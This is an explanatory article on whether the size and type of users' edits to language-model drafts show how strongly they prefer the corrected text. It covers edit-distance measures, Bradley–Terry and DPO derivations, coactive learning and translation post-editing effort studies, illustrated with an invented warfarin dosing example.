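# Edit distance and edit type as measures of preference strength

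## What do edit distance, edit type and preference strength measure?

Edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turn one text into another. Spell checkers use it to find the most likely correction for a misspelt word, and biologists use closely related measures to compare gene sequences. In work on language models, it measures how much a person changed a model's text. For example, doctors correct clinical notes that software drafted from recorded consultations, translators fix machine translations, and office workers rewrite emails that a model drafted. Each correction yields a pair of texts, the model's draft and the version the person was willing to use, and developers can train later models on these pairs.

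Training on corrections normally uses only the fact that the person preferred the corrected text. But a correction also has a size and a kind. A doctor who rewrites half a note may have disliked it more than one who moves a comma, and a change of dose probably matters more than a change of tone. Whether size and kind show how strongly someone prefers the corrected text is an empirical question, and it is easy to get confused about it without separating the distance between the two texts, the type of change and the strength of the preference.

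### From a correction to a preference pair

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Usually a model writes both responses and a paid annotator picks one. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes how to get pairs from users' corrections instead, without an annotator. The model writes a draft *y* for a prompt *x*, the user edits it into *y′*, and the edit implies that the user prefers *y′* to *y*. Only one of the two texts comes from the model, so these pairs differ statistically from the usual ones.

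Some developers ask annotators for edits. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 language models, describes annotators who pick the better of two responses and may then improve it by hand. An edited response ranks above the chosen one, which ranks above the rejected one.

An invented example shows how little of a correction survives in the pair. Take a medication instruction of 40 tokens, where a token is a single word or number and punctuation does not count. (Language models work with smaller units, often pieces of words, so their own counts would differ.)

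> Take 50 mg of warfarin by mouth once a day with water. Avoid alcohol while you are on this medicine because it can make serious bleeding more likely. Do not drink alcohol while you are being treated with this drug.

The sentences have 12, 16 and 12 tokens. Warfarin slows blood clotting, and the dose the doctor intended is 5 mg. Three people each make one correction to this draft:

- Edit A changes "50" to "5".
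- Edit B deletes the last sentence, 12 tokens that repeat the advice of the sentence before.
- Edit C rewords the 16 tokens of the second sentence as "Do not have alcoholic drinks during treatment, since they raise the risk of a severe haemorrhage."

All three corrections produce the same record, with the corrected text chosen and the draft rejected. The label doesn't distinguish Edit A, which removed a tenfold overdose, from Edit C, which swapped one phrasing for another. "Chosen" also doesn't mean correct. Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative beside it. After Edit B or Edit C, the chosen text still contains the 50 mg dose.

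Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, show why the loss matters when a developer has to choose between models. In their example, one model removes a dangerous medical error on a single prompt, an improvement worth 100 units to the user, while another improves spelling and style on two prompts, worth 0.2 units each. Counting wins favours the second model by two to one. They also prove that no training algorithm that uses only "this one is better" labels can always find the most preferred of the models available to it, because the labels do not show how to trade an improvement on one prompt against an improvement on another.

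### Counting the edits

The standard count is Levenshtein distance, which the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein introduced in 1965 in work on error-correcting codes. It allows three operations, each at a cost of one: inserting a unit, deleting a unit, and substituting one unit for another. The distance is the lowest total cost that turns the first text into the second. A small alignment, in tokens:

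| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Take | two | tablets | – | daily |
| Corrected | Take | one | tablet | every | day |
| Operation | none | substitute | substitute | insert | substitute |

The distance is 4. Fewer operations would not be enough, because "Take" is the only word the two texts share and each of the other four words in the corrected text needs its own operation.

For longer texts a computer finds the minimum by working up from the beginnings of both. Write *d*(*i*, *j*) for the distance between the first *i* units of the draft and the first *j* units of the corrected text. Then

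$$d(i,j)=\min\{\,d(i-1,j)+1,\;\; d(i,j-1)+1,\;\; d(i-1,j-1)+c\,\}$$

where *c* is 0 if the *i*-th and *j*-th units match and 1 if they do not. The three options are a deletion, an insertion, and a match or substitution.

The unit changes the result. Turning "two" into "one" costs one edit in tokens and three in characters, while turning "tablets" into "tablet" costs one either way. Raw counts also grow with the length of the text, so researchers usually divide by a length to get a normalised edit distance. They do not all divide by the same length, and in the medication example this matters:

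| | Edit distance (tokens) | Divided by draft length | Divided by corrected length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A (dose) | 1 | 1/40 = 0.025 | 1/40 = 0.025 |
| Edit B (repetition) | 12 | 12/40 = 0.30 | 12/28 = 0.43 |
| Edit C (rewording) | 16 | 16/40 = 0.40 | 16/40 = 0.40 |

Edit C has an edit distance of 16 because the old and new sentences are equally long and share no words. Dividing by the draft's length ranks the edits C, B, A from largest to smallest. Dividing by the corrected text's length puts B ahead of C, because B is a deletion and so also reduces the divisor. If we count characters instead of words, the draft's length is 214, including spaces and punctuation. Edit A then drops from 0.025 to just under 0.005, while Edit B stays at about 0.30. Edit A has the smallest value under all of these conventions.

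Translation researchers mostly use a variant called HTER, human-targeted translation edit rate. In its common form it is

$$\text{HTER}=\frac{\text{insertions}+\text{deletions}+\text{substitutions}+\text{shifts}}{\text{number of words in the corrected text}}$$

The measure adds a new type of edit, the shift, which moves a run of words to another place. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006), which introduced the measure, counts a shift as one edit however long the run and however far it moves. One of its examples compares the machine output "this week the Saudis denied information published in the new york times" with a 13-word reference translation that begins "Saudi Arabia denied this week" and has "American" before the newspaper's name. One shift, two substitutions and one insertion make 4 edits, or 31%. Plain Levenshtein distance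 has no shift, so the same pair takes 6 edits, or 46%. The difference grows with the length of the block moved. Moving a 12-token sentence to the top of a page takes 1 edit under HTER and can take 24 under Levenshtein distance, 12 deletions and 12 insertions.

In the original HTER procedure, Snover and colleagues divided the number of edits by the average length of independent reference translations, because annotators who knew the formula could otherwise lower the score by writing long corrections. Ordinary users' corrections come with no such references, so the number of edits has to be divided by the length of the corrected text instead. The annotators also received coaching in how to keep the number of edits down, and Snover and colleagues warn that people without that incentive produce much higher scores. The original HTER therefore estimates the smallest adequate repair, while the edits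 of a doctor or a novelist working on their own text include that repair plus anything else they wanted to change.

### What a change does, and what it prevents

Edit type classifies a change by what it does to the text. Assigning a type requires first deciding where one edit stops and the next begins. Levenshtein operations don't help with this because they don't record the purpose of a change. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), a study of how clinicians edit notes drafted by an AI product, uses the "atomic edit", which is the smallest textual change that comes from a single intention of the editor. By that definition, Edits A, B and C are one edit each, whether they change one token or sixteen.

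Their taxonomy draws on 30,000 patient encounters in more than 50 medical specialties. It divides edits to clinical content into corrections of factual errors, corrections of omissions, condensation, and adjustments of specificity or stated confidence. Changes to format, organisation and style form a separate, non-clinical group. Edit A is a factual correction, Edit B is closest to condensation, and Edit C is stylistic. These types describe an edit more fully than edit distance does, but they depend on intentions, which the text does not show. Jeong and colleagues had a language model infer the intentions from the two versions, so an edit type is a judgment, unlike an edit distance.

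They also record whether the model's input supported the change. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one addition or alteration that the input did not support, for instance because the clinician knew something that nobody had said during the recording. If the doctor had lowered the warfarin dose after the model wrote the instruction, Edit A would be just as large and just as important for the patient, but it would not reveal any fault in the model.

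Severity is a separate property that describes how much harm or loss of quality an error would cause if it stayed in. Two factual corrections can differ greatly in severity. Correcting "with water" to "after food" usually matters less than correcting "50" to "5". The translation industry has graded severity for decades. *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (Fischer and Läubli, 2020) describes one widely adopted standard with three levels (minor, major and critical) and another with two. A qualified reviewer counts the errors of each type, multiplies by weights for severity, and rejects the translation if the total passes a threshold. Such a score includes severity because a person supplied it. The paper's own experiment also measured correction by character edit distance, and used "high effort" for segments with more than five changed characters. Edit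 A, which changes one character, would not meet that threshold on its own.

### Preference strength and what a label records of it

Preference strength is a difference in utility. If *u*(*x*, *y*) measures how good text *y* is to the person judging it, given the prompt *x*, then the strength of the preference for a corrected text *y′* over *y* is *u*(*x*, *y′*) − *u*(*x*, *y*). The sign shows which text the person prefers, and the magnitude shows how strongly. Utility is meant to be on a scale where a difference of 5 is worth as much as five separate improvements of 1.

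Edit distance ranks the three corrections in the order C, B, A. A patient would probably rank A first, far ahead of the other two, and might be indifferent to C. A copy editor who doesn't know the normal warfarin dose might rank B first. Preference strength therefore depends on who is judging, while edit distance depends only on the texts. Misra and colleagues nonetheless assume that a larger edit indicates a more deficient draft, which needs a separate argument.

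Since utility is not observable, researchers estimate it from choices, and nearly always with the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y' \succ y \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y')-r(x,y)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers *y′* to *y*. On the right, *r* is a score that stands in for utility. A model trained to produce such scores is a reward model, and the difference between the two scores is the reward gap. The judge picks *y′* 50% of the time when the gap is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3. Only the gap matters, since adding the same constant to both scores leaves the probability unchanged. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects the arguments for the formula, including one that it is the simplest model of paired comparisons under plausible constraints. Simplicity is a reason to use the formula, but it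 is hardly evidence that people choose this way.

A single label shows which version was preferred, but not how strongly. If one judge compares a pair once and picks *y′*, the probability of that observation keeps rising as the gap grows. The best-fitting gap for that pair on its own is therefore infinite, whether the edit corrects a dose or a comma. Corrections usually provide only one such comparison, because one user makes one edit to one draft.

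Many labels on the same pair make it possible to estimate the strength of a preference, but the estimate depends on an assumption about noise. Suppose 90 of 100 judges prefer *y′*. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that into a gap of 2.2. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between short video clips, added the assumption that a person answers at random 10% of the time. With that assumption, the same 90 votes imply a gap of 2.8. At 95 votes, the plain formula gives 2.9, but the adjusted one gives no finite answer because random answers alone account for all five dissenting votes.

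Economists have long known that choices alone reveal nothing about the direction or strength of preferences unless the analyst assumes something about the noise (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018, *Time Will Tell*). A person may choose one option most of the time and still value the other more on average, if the noise often pushes slightly towards the first and occasionally pushes strongly towards the second. This cannot happen if the noise is symmetric. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) notes that analysts of real data don't know the exact distribution of the noise.

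Whitfill and Slocum raise a more basic objection than one about the shape of the noise. Choice frequencies measure how reliably people agree on which text is better, rather than how much better it is. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake, and accurate health advice to dangerous advice, so the formula assigns both comparisons about the same gap. Edits A and B would both come out near 100% among judges who know the correct dose, and Edit C perhaps near 50%. This would at least put C last, but it would still rate an overdose about the same as a redundant sentence.

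Most current training on pairs builds on this formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to apply it to a language model without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, minimises the following loss for each pair:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

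Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training, and β is a constant that controls how far the two may diverge. Each fraction compares a text's current probability with its probability under the reference, and the expression in the large brackets serves as the reward gap. DPO makes a larger update when the model's implied scores currently put the two texts in the wrong order. The formula has no term for how much the user cares about the difference between them.

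Even when annotators grade their preferences, training often discards the grades. Lambert describes early work that collected judgments on an eight-point scale and then reduced them to a binary signal. Some later losses keep the grade by subtracting a margin from the gap, so the model has to separate a strongly preferred text further from the rejected one. Without a margin, the corrections to the dose, the repetition and the wording all enter the DPO loss with the same label and nominal weight.

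## Why might a larger edit mean a stronger preference?

People rarely spend time changing a text that already suits them, so if someone rewrites most of a draft, it probably fell well short of what they wanted. Some researchers therefore define the best draft as the one that needs the least editing. Another version of the argument assumes that a person makes an edit only if the result seems worth the effort. This assumes less about people, but it supports a much weaker conclusion.

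### Edit distance as a cost

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) uses edit distance to measure the effort of using a writing assistant. In each round, the assistant writes a draft and the user edits it. The effort is the Levenshtein distance between the two versions, in tokens, and the aim is to keep the total across rounds low. The paper's framework, PRELUDE, assumes that a hidden preference drives the edits and can be described in words, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". Its algorithm, CIPHER, uses a language model to infer the preference behind each past edit. For a new document, it retrieves the preferences inferred from similar documents and adds them to the prompt.

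Gao and colleagues had GPT-4 play the user, with a different preference for each source of documents. GPT-4 first checked whether each draft met the preference and edited only those that didn't. The researchers added this check because GPT-4, when asked to edit without it, changed every draft, including those that already met the preference. A positive edit distance can therefore come from an instruction to edit rather than from dissatisfaction with the draft.

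These are the total edit distances over 200 documents per task, in tokens:

| | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| CIPHER (best version for each task) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference given in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by just under a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. Edit distance falls steeply when the assistant knows what the user wants, but this result was almost guaranteed because GPT-4 made the edits and was instructed to apply the preference.

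A small test with people is more informative. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries for quality and chose CIPHER's over those of the best competing method 73% of the time. CIPHER won only about a quarter of its comparisons against summaries written with the true preference. Edit distance ranks the three methods in the same order. Gao and colleagues also asked people to edit summaries to fit a given preference. The total edit distance per person, averaged over three people, was 211 for CIPHER's summaries and 98 for those written with the true preference. So a system whose drafts need less editing probably writes better drafts on average, but this doesn't show that the larger of two individual edits makes the larger improvement.

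If the edit distance is at or below a set threshold, CIPHER keeps its current guess about the user's preference, as if the user had confirmed it. With any threshold of one token or more, it would count Edit A, which corrects the tenfold overdose of warfarin, as approval of the draft.

### From edit cost to a probability of preference

Two of the same researchers, Dipendra Misra and Ge Gao, later worked on a theory of learning from edits. In the protocol of Misra and colleagues, a developer trains a model on a log of prompts, drafts and edited texts. The model then writes drafts for users over further rounds, and its loss in each round is the edit distance between its draft and the user's version.

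Let *q*(*y′* | *x*, *y*) be the probability that a user who receives draft *y* for prompt *x* turns it into *y′*. The expected edit cost of the draft is

$$c(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim q(\cdot\mid x,y)}\big[\Delta(y,y')\big]$$

where Δ is edit distance. This is an average over all the edits that users might make to the draft. If half of the users would change 2 tokens and half would change 20, the expected cost is 11, whichever edit the log happens to contain. A single recorded distance is only one noisy sample of it.

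The ideal model in this theory keeps the expected edit cost low without moving too far from the reference model π<sub>ref</sub>, which wrote the drafts in the log. A standard result gives its form:

$$\pi_\star(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. The constant β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a smaller β lets the ideal model put more probability on low-cost texts.

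The next step is an assumption about users, which Misra and colleagues call the balance equation:

$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi_\star(y'\mid x)}{\pi_\star(y\mid x)}$$

If the ideal model is three times as likely to write *y′* as *y*, then users who receive *y* must turn it into *y′* three times as often as users who receive *y′* turn it into *y*.

Now suppose the log contains the pair *y* and *y′*. Either the model wrote *y* and the user changed it to *y′*, or the reverse happened. The user's version counts as the preferred one, so the odds in favour of *y′* are

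$$\frac{P(y'\succ y\mid x)}{P(y\succ y'\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,q(y'\mid x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,q(y\mid x,y')}$$

The balance equation replaces the ratio of the two *q* terms with a ratio of ideal probabilities, and the formula for the ideal model then replaces those:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{-c(x,y')/\beta}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}}=e^{\,(c(x,y)-c(x,y'))/\beta}$$

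The reference probabilities cancel, and so does *Z*(*x*). Converting the odds to a probability gives

$$P(y'\succ y\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x,y)-c(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

The last line of the derivation in the paper's main text leaves out the division by β, but the proof in its appendix includes it. The omission matters to anyone using the formula, because β sets how many tokens of editing correspond to one unit of log-odds.

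This is the Bradley–Terry model with −*c*(*x*, *y*)/β as the reward, so the reward gap is the amount of editing that the correction saves the next user, divided by β. If the editor has finished, meaning that nobody would change *y′* any further, then *c*(*x*, *y′*) is 0 and

$$\log\frac{P(y'\succ y\mid x)}{P(y\succ y'\mid x)}=\frac{c(x,y)}{\beta}$$

Stated exactly, the intuition is that the log-odds of preferring the corrected text are proportional to the amount of editing the draft needs. If β is 5 tokens, users prefer the corrected version 73% of the time when the draft needs 5 tokens of editing and 95% of the time when it needs 15.

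But this result follows from an assumption and doesn't draw on observations of human editors. The ideal model is defined to rank texts by expected edit cost (adjusted for the reference model), and the balance equation requires users to follow that ranking. The derivation still serves its original purpose of justifying running DPO on edits when only one text in each pair comes from the model.

The dose correction is a hard case for the balance equation. Suppose that the 50 mg and 5 mg versions differ in nothing else that users would edit, and that the reference model is equally likely to write either. Their expected costs can then differ by at most one token. If β is 5, the balance equation implies that users change 5 mg to 50 mg at least 82% as often as they make the correct change. For Edit C, the 16-token rewording, the corresponding minimum is 4%. But doctors would surely undo the rewording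 more readily than they would restore the overdose. A smaller β makes the reversed dose rarer, but the largest log-odds that the formula allows for the rewording also rise and remain 16 times those for the dose.

The balance equation implies that if users never change *y′* into anything else, they never change anything else into *y′*. No edit can therefore produce a text that nobody would edit further, so the formula for a finished editor can hold only approximately, where further edits are rare. In the worked example that Misra and colleagues give of users who satisfy their assumptions, there are ten possible texts and an extra 50% chance that users jump straight to the best one, but users who start with the best text still change it 45% of the time. Every change in that example also has the same cost, however much text it affects, so the example cannot illustrate a link between larger edits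 and stronger preferences.

### Two simulated users who want the same text

Misra and colleagues adapted Gao's tasks, using the language model Qwen 3 32B as the simulated user and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant. They collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each of two versions of the user. The "strong" user has a list of preferences and edits the draft to meet all of them. The "weak" user has the same list but edits for only a random selection of the items each time. A text that meets the whole list satisfies both users, so they have the same optimum but differ in how much they edit.

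This design makes it harder to infer preference strength from edit size. Suppose a draft violates four preferences, each taking 10 tokens to fix, and the weak user fixes two at a time. The draft's expected edit cost is 40 tokens for the strong user and 20 for the weak one, while a text that meets all four preferences has an edit cost of zero for both. With β at 5, the finished-editor formula gives log-odds of 8 for the strong user and 4 for the weak one on the same two texts. The log-odds differ because the strong user fixes more at a time, although nothing in the set-up makes the weak user care less about the result. Giving each user a separate β might make edits by the same person comparable, but a developer would have to know who made each edit and estimate β for each user.

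After training, each model wrote 200 drafts per task for the strong user. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the draft's length, so 1 means as many edits as the draft has tokens:

| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edited texts | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
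| DPO on draft and edited text | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models during the test | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation worked much better for summaries when the training edits were large. The theory predicts this, because the strong user's versions are closer to the optimum and so better to copy. DPO, which uses the edits as preferences, did not benefit from larger edits. With DPO, the two sets of edits led to the same result for emails, and training on the strong user's edits did worse than no training for summaries. That last result may have little to do with preferences, because the models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and Misra and colleagues had to trim the output. The contrast between imitation and DPO persisted when another language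 model, Llama 3.3 70B, replaced the original test user.

None of the losses in the table includes the size of an edit. Misra and colleagues analysed a method that learns from it directly. The method fits a model that predicts the edit distance from the prompt and the draft, then uses reinforcement learning to train the assistant towards drafts with a low predicted edit distance. They proved a bound on how much data the method needs but did not run it, citing the difficulty of implementation. The method in the table's last row uses edit distance only to compare whole models. It tries the models from the three rows above it and increasingly uses the one whose drafts have needed the least editing. That can work even if the size of any single edit reveals very little.

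Every result is also measured by edit distance, so the experiments could not have shown that users who edit less are more satisfied. Jeong and colleagues object that the edits in Gao's set-up are entirely simulated and use no data on how real users edit. The simulation also leaves out edits that add information the model never had, and Jeong and colleagues found such edits to be common among clinicians. Misra and colleagues leave a study with human users to future work.

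### What an edit must be worth to the person who makes it

The effort argument doesn't need a balance equation. Let *k*(*y*, *y′*) be the cost to a person of turning *y* into *y′*, in the same units as their utility *u*. A person who weighs the two makes the edit only if

$$u(x,y')-u(x,y)\;\ge\;k(y,y')$$

People make an edit when the change is worth more to them than the effort, so the effort is a lower bound on the strength of their preference. It doesn't give an upper bound, because people also make easy edits that matter a great deal to them.

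Suppose changing a token takes effort worth 0.1 units. Edit A then shows that the corrected dose is worth at least 0.1 units to the person who corrected it, and Edit C shows that the new wording is worth at least 1.6 units to the person who chose it. Both edits are rational if the dose correction is worth 100 units and the rewording 2. In that case, A is worth 50 times as much as C, even though C's lower bound is 16 times as high as A's.

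Even the lower bound holds only under some conditions. It applies to the improvement the editor expects, and editors can be wrong. It fails for editors who make changes because someone told them to, as GPT-4 did before Gao's team added the preliminary check. It is also measured in effort, so it becomes a bound in tokens only if effort is proportional to edit distance.

When someone considers an edit and decides against it, that puts an upper bound on how much they value the change. If the person who corrected the dose also considered rewording the second sentence but left it alone, the rewording was worth less than 1.6 units to them. This works only for changes the person considered. The person who made Edit C presumably didn't notice the 50 mg dose they left in place, since nobody values avoiding an overdose at less than 0.1 units.

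Even if an edit's size sets only a lower bound on preference strength, size and strength can still be correlated, because people skip long edits that would bring only small gains. Suppose the values of possible corrections follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 units (many small values and a few large ones) and do not depend on length. People make only the corrections that are worth the effort. For an exponential distribution, the average excess over any threshold equals the mean, so the corrections people make are worth an average of 5 units more than the effort they take, which comes to 5.1 units for one-token corrections and 6.6 for 16-token corrections. If we picked one correction of each length at random from those people make, the 16-token correction would be worth more 63% of the time.

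If each token takes 1 unit of effort instead of 0.1, that figure rises to 98%. The intuition therefore holds best when editing takes a lot of effort relative to what is at stake, as it may when a busy person tidies up a routine email. It is weakest when a few keystrokes can prevent serious harm. In those cases, the assumption that an edit's value is unrelated to its length could also fail, if the most valuable corrections tend to be changes to a single number or a "not".

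### Coactive learning

Coactive learning, a branch of machine learning, starts from a similar lower bound. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) modelled a system that proposes something, such as a ranking of search results or a translation, to a user who returns an improved version. They picture the user searching a limited set of options for something better, though not necessarily the best possible. The system never observes how much better the user's version is.

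To prove that a system can learn from such feedback, they needed to assume something about the size of the improvements:

$$u(x,y')-u(x,y)\;\ge\;\alpha\,\big(u(x,y^{*})-u(x,y)\big)-\xi$$

Here *y*\* is the best possible text, α is a number above 0 and at most 1, and ξ allows for corrections that fall short of the bound or make the text worse. If a draft is 10 units below the best text, α is 0.2 and ξ is 0, the correction must gain at least 2 units. This lower bound is a share of the possible gain and doesn't depend on effort or edit distance. A three-word fix can close much more of the gap than a long rewrite.

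Their learning algorithm scores a text by a weighted sum of its features. After each correction, it adds the features of the corrected version to the weights and subtracts those of the original. This update doesn't require the value of α, and edit size matters only insofar as a longer edit changes more features. If every correction meets the bound with ξ at 0, the average shortfall from the best text shrinks in proportion to 1/(α√*T*) over *T* rounds, so weaker corrections slow the learning but don't prevent it. In a simulated ranking task, lowering α from 1 to 0.1 increased the shortfall by much less than the factor of ten that the formula permits, because many corrections were better than the minimum.

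Shivaswamy and Joachims also checked whether behaviour shows even the direction of a preference. Using data from 16 students who had answered questions with Google, they moved the results that each student clicked to the top of the list. By human relevance ratings, the new ranking was better for about 60% of the queries, worse for about 10% and no different for the rest. Clicks are a vaguer signal than edits, but a method that learns from behaviour has to tolerate some preference pairs that are the wrong way round.

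Research in this area first treated effort as something to reduce, a decade before PRELUDE. In *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014) studied problems in which an expert can make only small, local improvements, and aimed to minimise the expert's total effort over time. They tried updates that take this effort into account, and "passive-aggressive" updates, which change the model just enough to fit each new correction. Algorithms based on a simpler update rule were quite effective, and the passive-aggressive ones gave no significant gain.

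*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to language models. Its algorithm, CoRLL, applies DPO to each draft and its edited version, and ignores the size of the edit. An expert model stood in for the user. In one experiment on summaries, the expert rewrote only the last five tokens of each draft, and the researchers kept a pair for training only if the edit had raised the expert's reward for the text. The 7-billion-parameter model being trained still improved steadily. Other runs included edits that lowered the reward. These eventually made up more than 35% of the pairs for summaries and more than 45% for a general assistant, but both models kept learning.

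Tucker and colleagues also varied the quality of the corrections, from an α of 0.1 to an α of 1, in a smaller task of writing positive film reviews. Better corrections led to faster learning, so the size of an improvement is useful information. They could control that size because their simulation supplied the true reward of every text, which a log of human edits doesn't contain.

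## Does edit distance track the effort of correcting a text?

The lower bound from the effort argument carries over to edit distance only if longer edits take proportionally more effort. Translation researchers have studied this relationship for more than twenty years, because agencies pay people to correct machine output (post-editing) and want to know how long it will take. They find that sentences with more edits usually take more effort, but the correlation is only moderate, and it mostly gets weaker when the effort is in thinking rather than typing.

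### Time, keystrokes and thinking

Most of these studies follow the translation scholar Hans Krings, who in 2001 divided post-editing effort into three kinds:

- Temporal effort is the time the correction takes.
- Technical effort is the physical work, such as typing, cutting and pasting.
- Cognitive effort is the thinking needed to find the errors and decide how to correct them.

Koponen explains in *Comparing human perceptions of post-editing effort with post-editing operations* (2012) that Krings saw the time spent correcting a text as a combination of technical and cognitive effort, with cognitive effort the decisive part. Edit distance measures only some of the technical effort, because it compares the draft with the finished text and so leaves out cursor movements and anything the editor typed and then deleted.

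Software can log time and keystrokes, but researchers have to infer thinking from pauses in typing or from eye movements. Sangal (2022), in *Evaluating MT Systems*, splits the thinking into understanding the machine translation and working out what to change. An editor has to read the translation even if nothing needs changing, in which case the edit distance is zero.

### How well the measures agree

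In *Estimating post-editing effort*, Scarton, Forcada and colleagues (2019) had five professional translators correct the same 1,047 segments, usually single sentences, of machine translation from English into Spanish. The translations came from 41 systems built for competitions between 2008 and 2012. The researchers ranked the segments by correction time per word and compared that ranking with rankings by other measures. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 that they are unrelated.

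Keystrokes per character had the highest correlation with time, at 0.76, followed by HTER at 0.69. Crowd workers' ratings of how well each draft conveyed the meaning had a correlation of 0.52. Edit distance to an independently written translation had a correlation of only 0.30, since a good draft can differ greatly from another good translation. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so HTER accounts for just under half of the variation in the time ranking.

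Ahsan, Mujadia and Sharma (2021), in *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction*, measured all three kinds of effort. Ten translators worked through 200 sentences from news articles, correcting machine translations of half of them and translating the other half from scratch. The researchers excluded one translator who had accepted 68% of the machine translations unchanged. They counted any gap of more than a second between keystrokes as a pause.

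In *Correlations of perceived post-editing effort with measurements of actual effort*, Moorkens, O'Brien and colleagues (2015) had four experienced translators correct Portuguese translations of 80 segments from Wikipedia articles about Paraguay and Bolivia. An eye tracker recorded the translators' fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot.

The table shows how closely HTER, or an equivalent edit rate, followed each measure of effort. The studies differ in their languages, systems and statistics, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

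| Correlation of edit rate with | Scarton and colleagues | Ahsan and colleagues | Moorkens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Keystrokes | – | 0.70 | – |
| Number of pauses | – | 0.49 | – |
| Average length of pauses | – | about 0 | – |
| Number of fixations | – | – | 0.43 |
| Average length of fixations | – | – | 0.76 |

In the English–Hindi study, HTER correlated most strongly with keystrokes and more weakly with pauses. Translators paused for an average of about 37 seconds before they did anything to a machine-translated sentence, and the length of this pause had a correlation of about 0 with HTER.

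In the eye-tracking study, correction time correlated at 0.94 with the number of fixations, so it depended much more on how much the translators looked at the text than on how much they changed it. But heavily edited segments had longer fixations, which researchers take as a sign of harder thinking, so edit rate tracked cognitive effort well by that measure. The study had only four translators, which is too few to be conclusive.

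Pauses are also hard to interpret. *Average Pause Ratio as an Indicator of Cognitive Effort in Post-Editing* (2012) combined the number and length of pauses into one measure, which was higher for less demanding segments. But the study used counts of editing events to judge how demanding a segment was, which assumes a link between editing and thinking. Koponen, Aziz and colleagues (2012), in *Post-editing time as a measure of cognitive effort*, proposed using time instead, because it includes at least some of the thinking that edit counts miss.

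### Where edits and effort come apart

In her earlier study, Koponen looked for segments where the number of edits did not match the effort translators expected. Three professional translators had rated machine translations of English news into Spanish, from 1 (needs retranslating) to 5 (needs little or no editing). She picked 37 segments that the raters expected to need heavy editing but that had an HTER of 0.33 or less, and 35 that they expected to need little editing but that had an HTER of at least 0.45. For each group, she chose an equal number of segments with similar HTER but the opposite kind of rating.

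Among the lightly edited segments, those that looked hard were about twice as long as those that looked easy (40 tokens against 19), though editors had changed almost the same share of the words in each (23% and 21%). The hard-looking segments also had more words in the wrong place, with 24% of tokens moved against 15%. Among the heavily edited segments, those that looked easy had more words that only needed a different form, such as another verb ending.

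In the lightly edited group, moving words two or more positions was among the features most closely linked to a low rating. Levenshtein distance penalizes moving a block of words more than HTER does, so it may come closer to the perceived effort of reordering.

Koponen chose extreme cases, which can show what kinds of edits make edit distance and effort diverge, but not how often they diverge. Her ratings are also guesses about effort, and people often disagree when they guess. When Moorkens and colleagues asked six translators to predict the effort for each of 80 segments on a three-point scale, all six agreed on only 13. Unlike Koponen's raters, theirs did not give long segments worse ratings.

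The three corrections to the warfarin instruction show how far edits, keystrokes and time can diverge:

- Edit A changes "50" to "5" with one keystroke. A careful doctor may first open the patient's record to check the dose, which takes far longer than the change and leaves no trace in the text.
- Edit B has an edit distance of 12 tokens, but the editor can select the repetitive sentence with the mouse and press the delete key once.
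- Edit C takes about 100 keystrokes if the editor types the new sentence straight through. Trying out other phrasings first would add to the time and the keystrokes but not to the edit distance.

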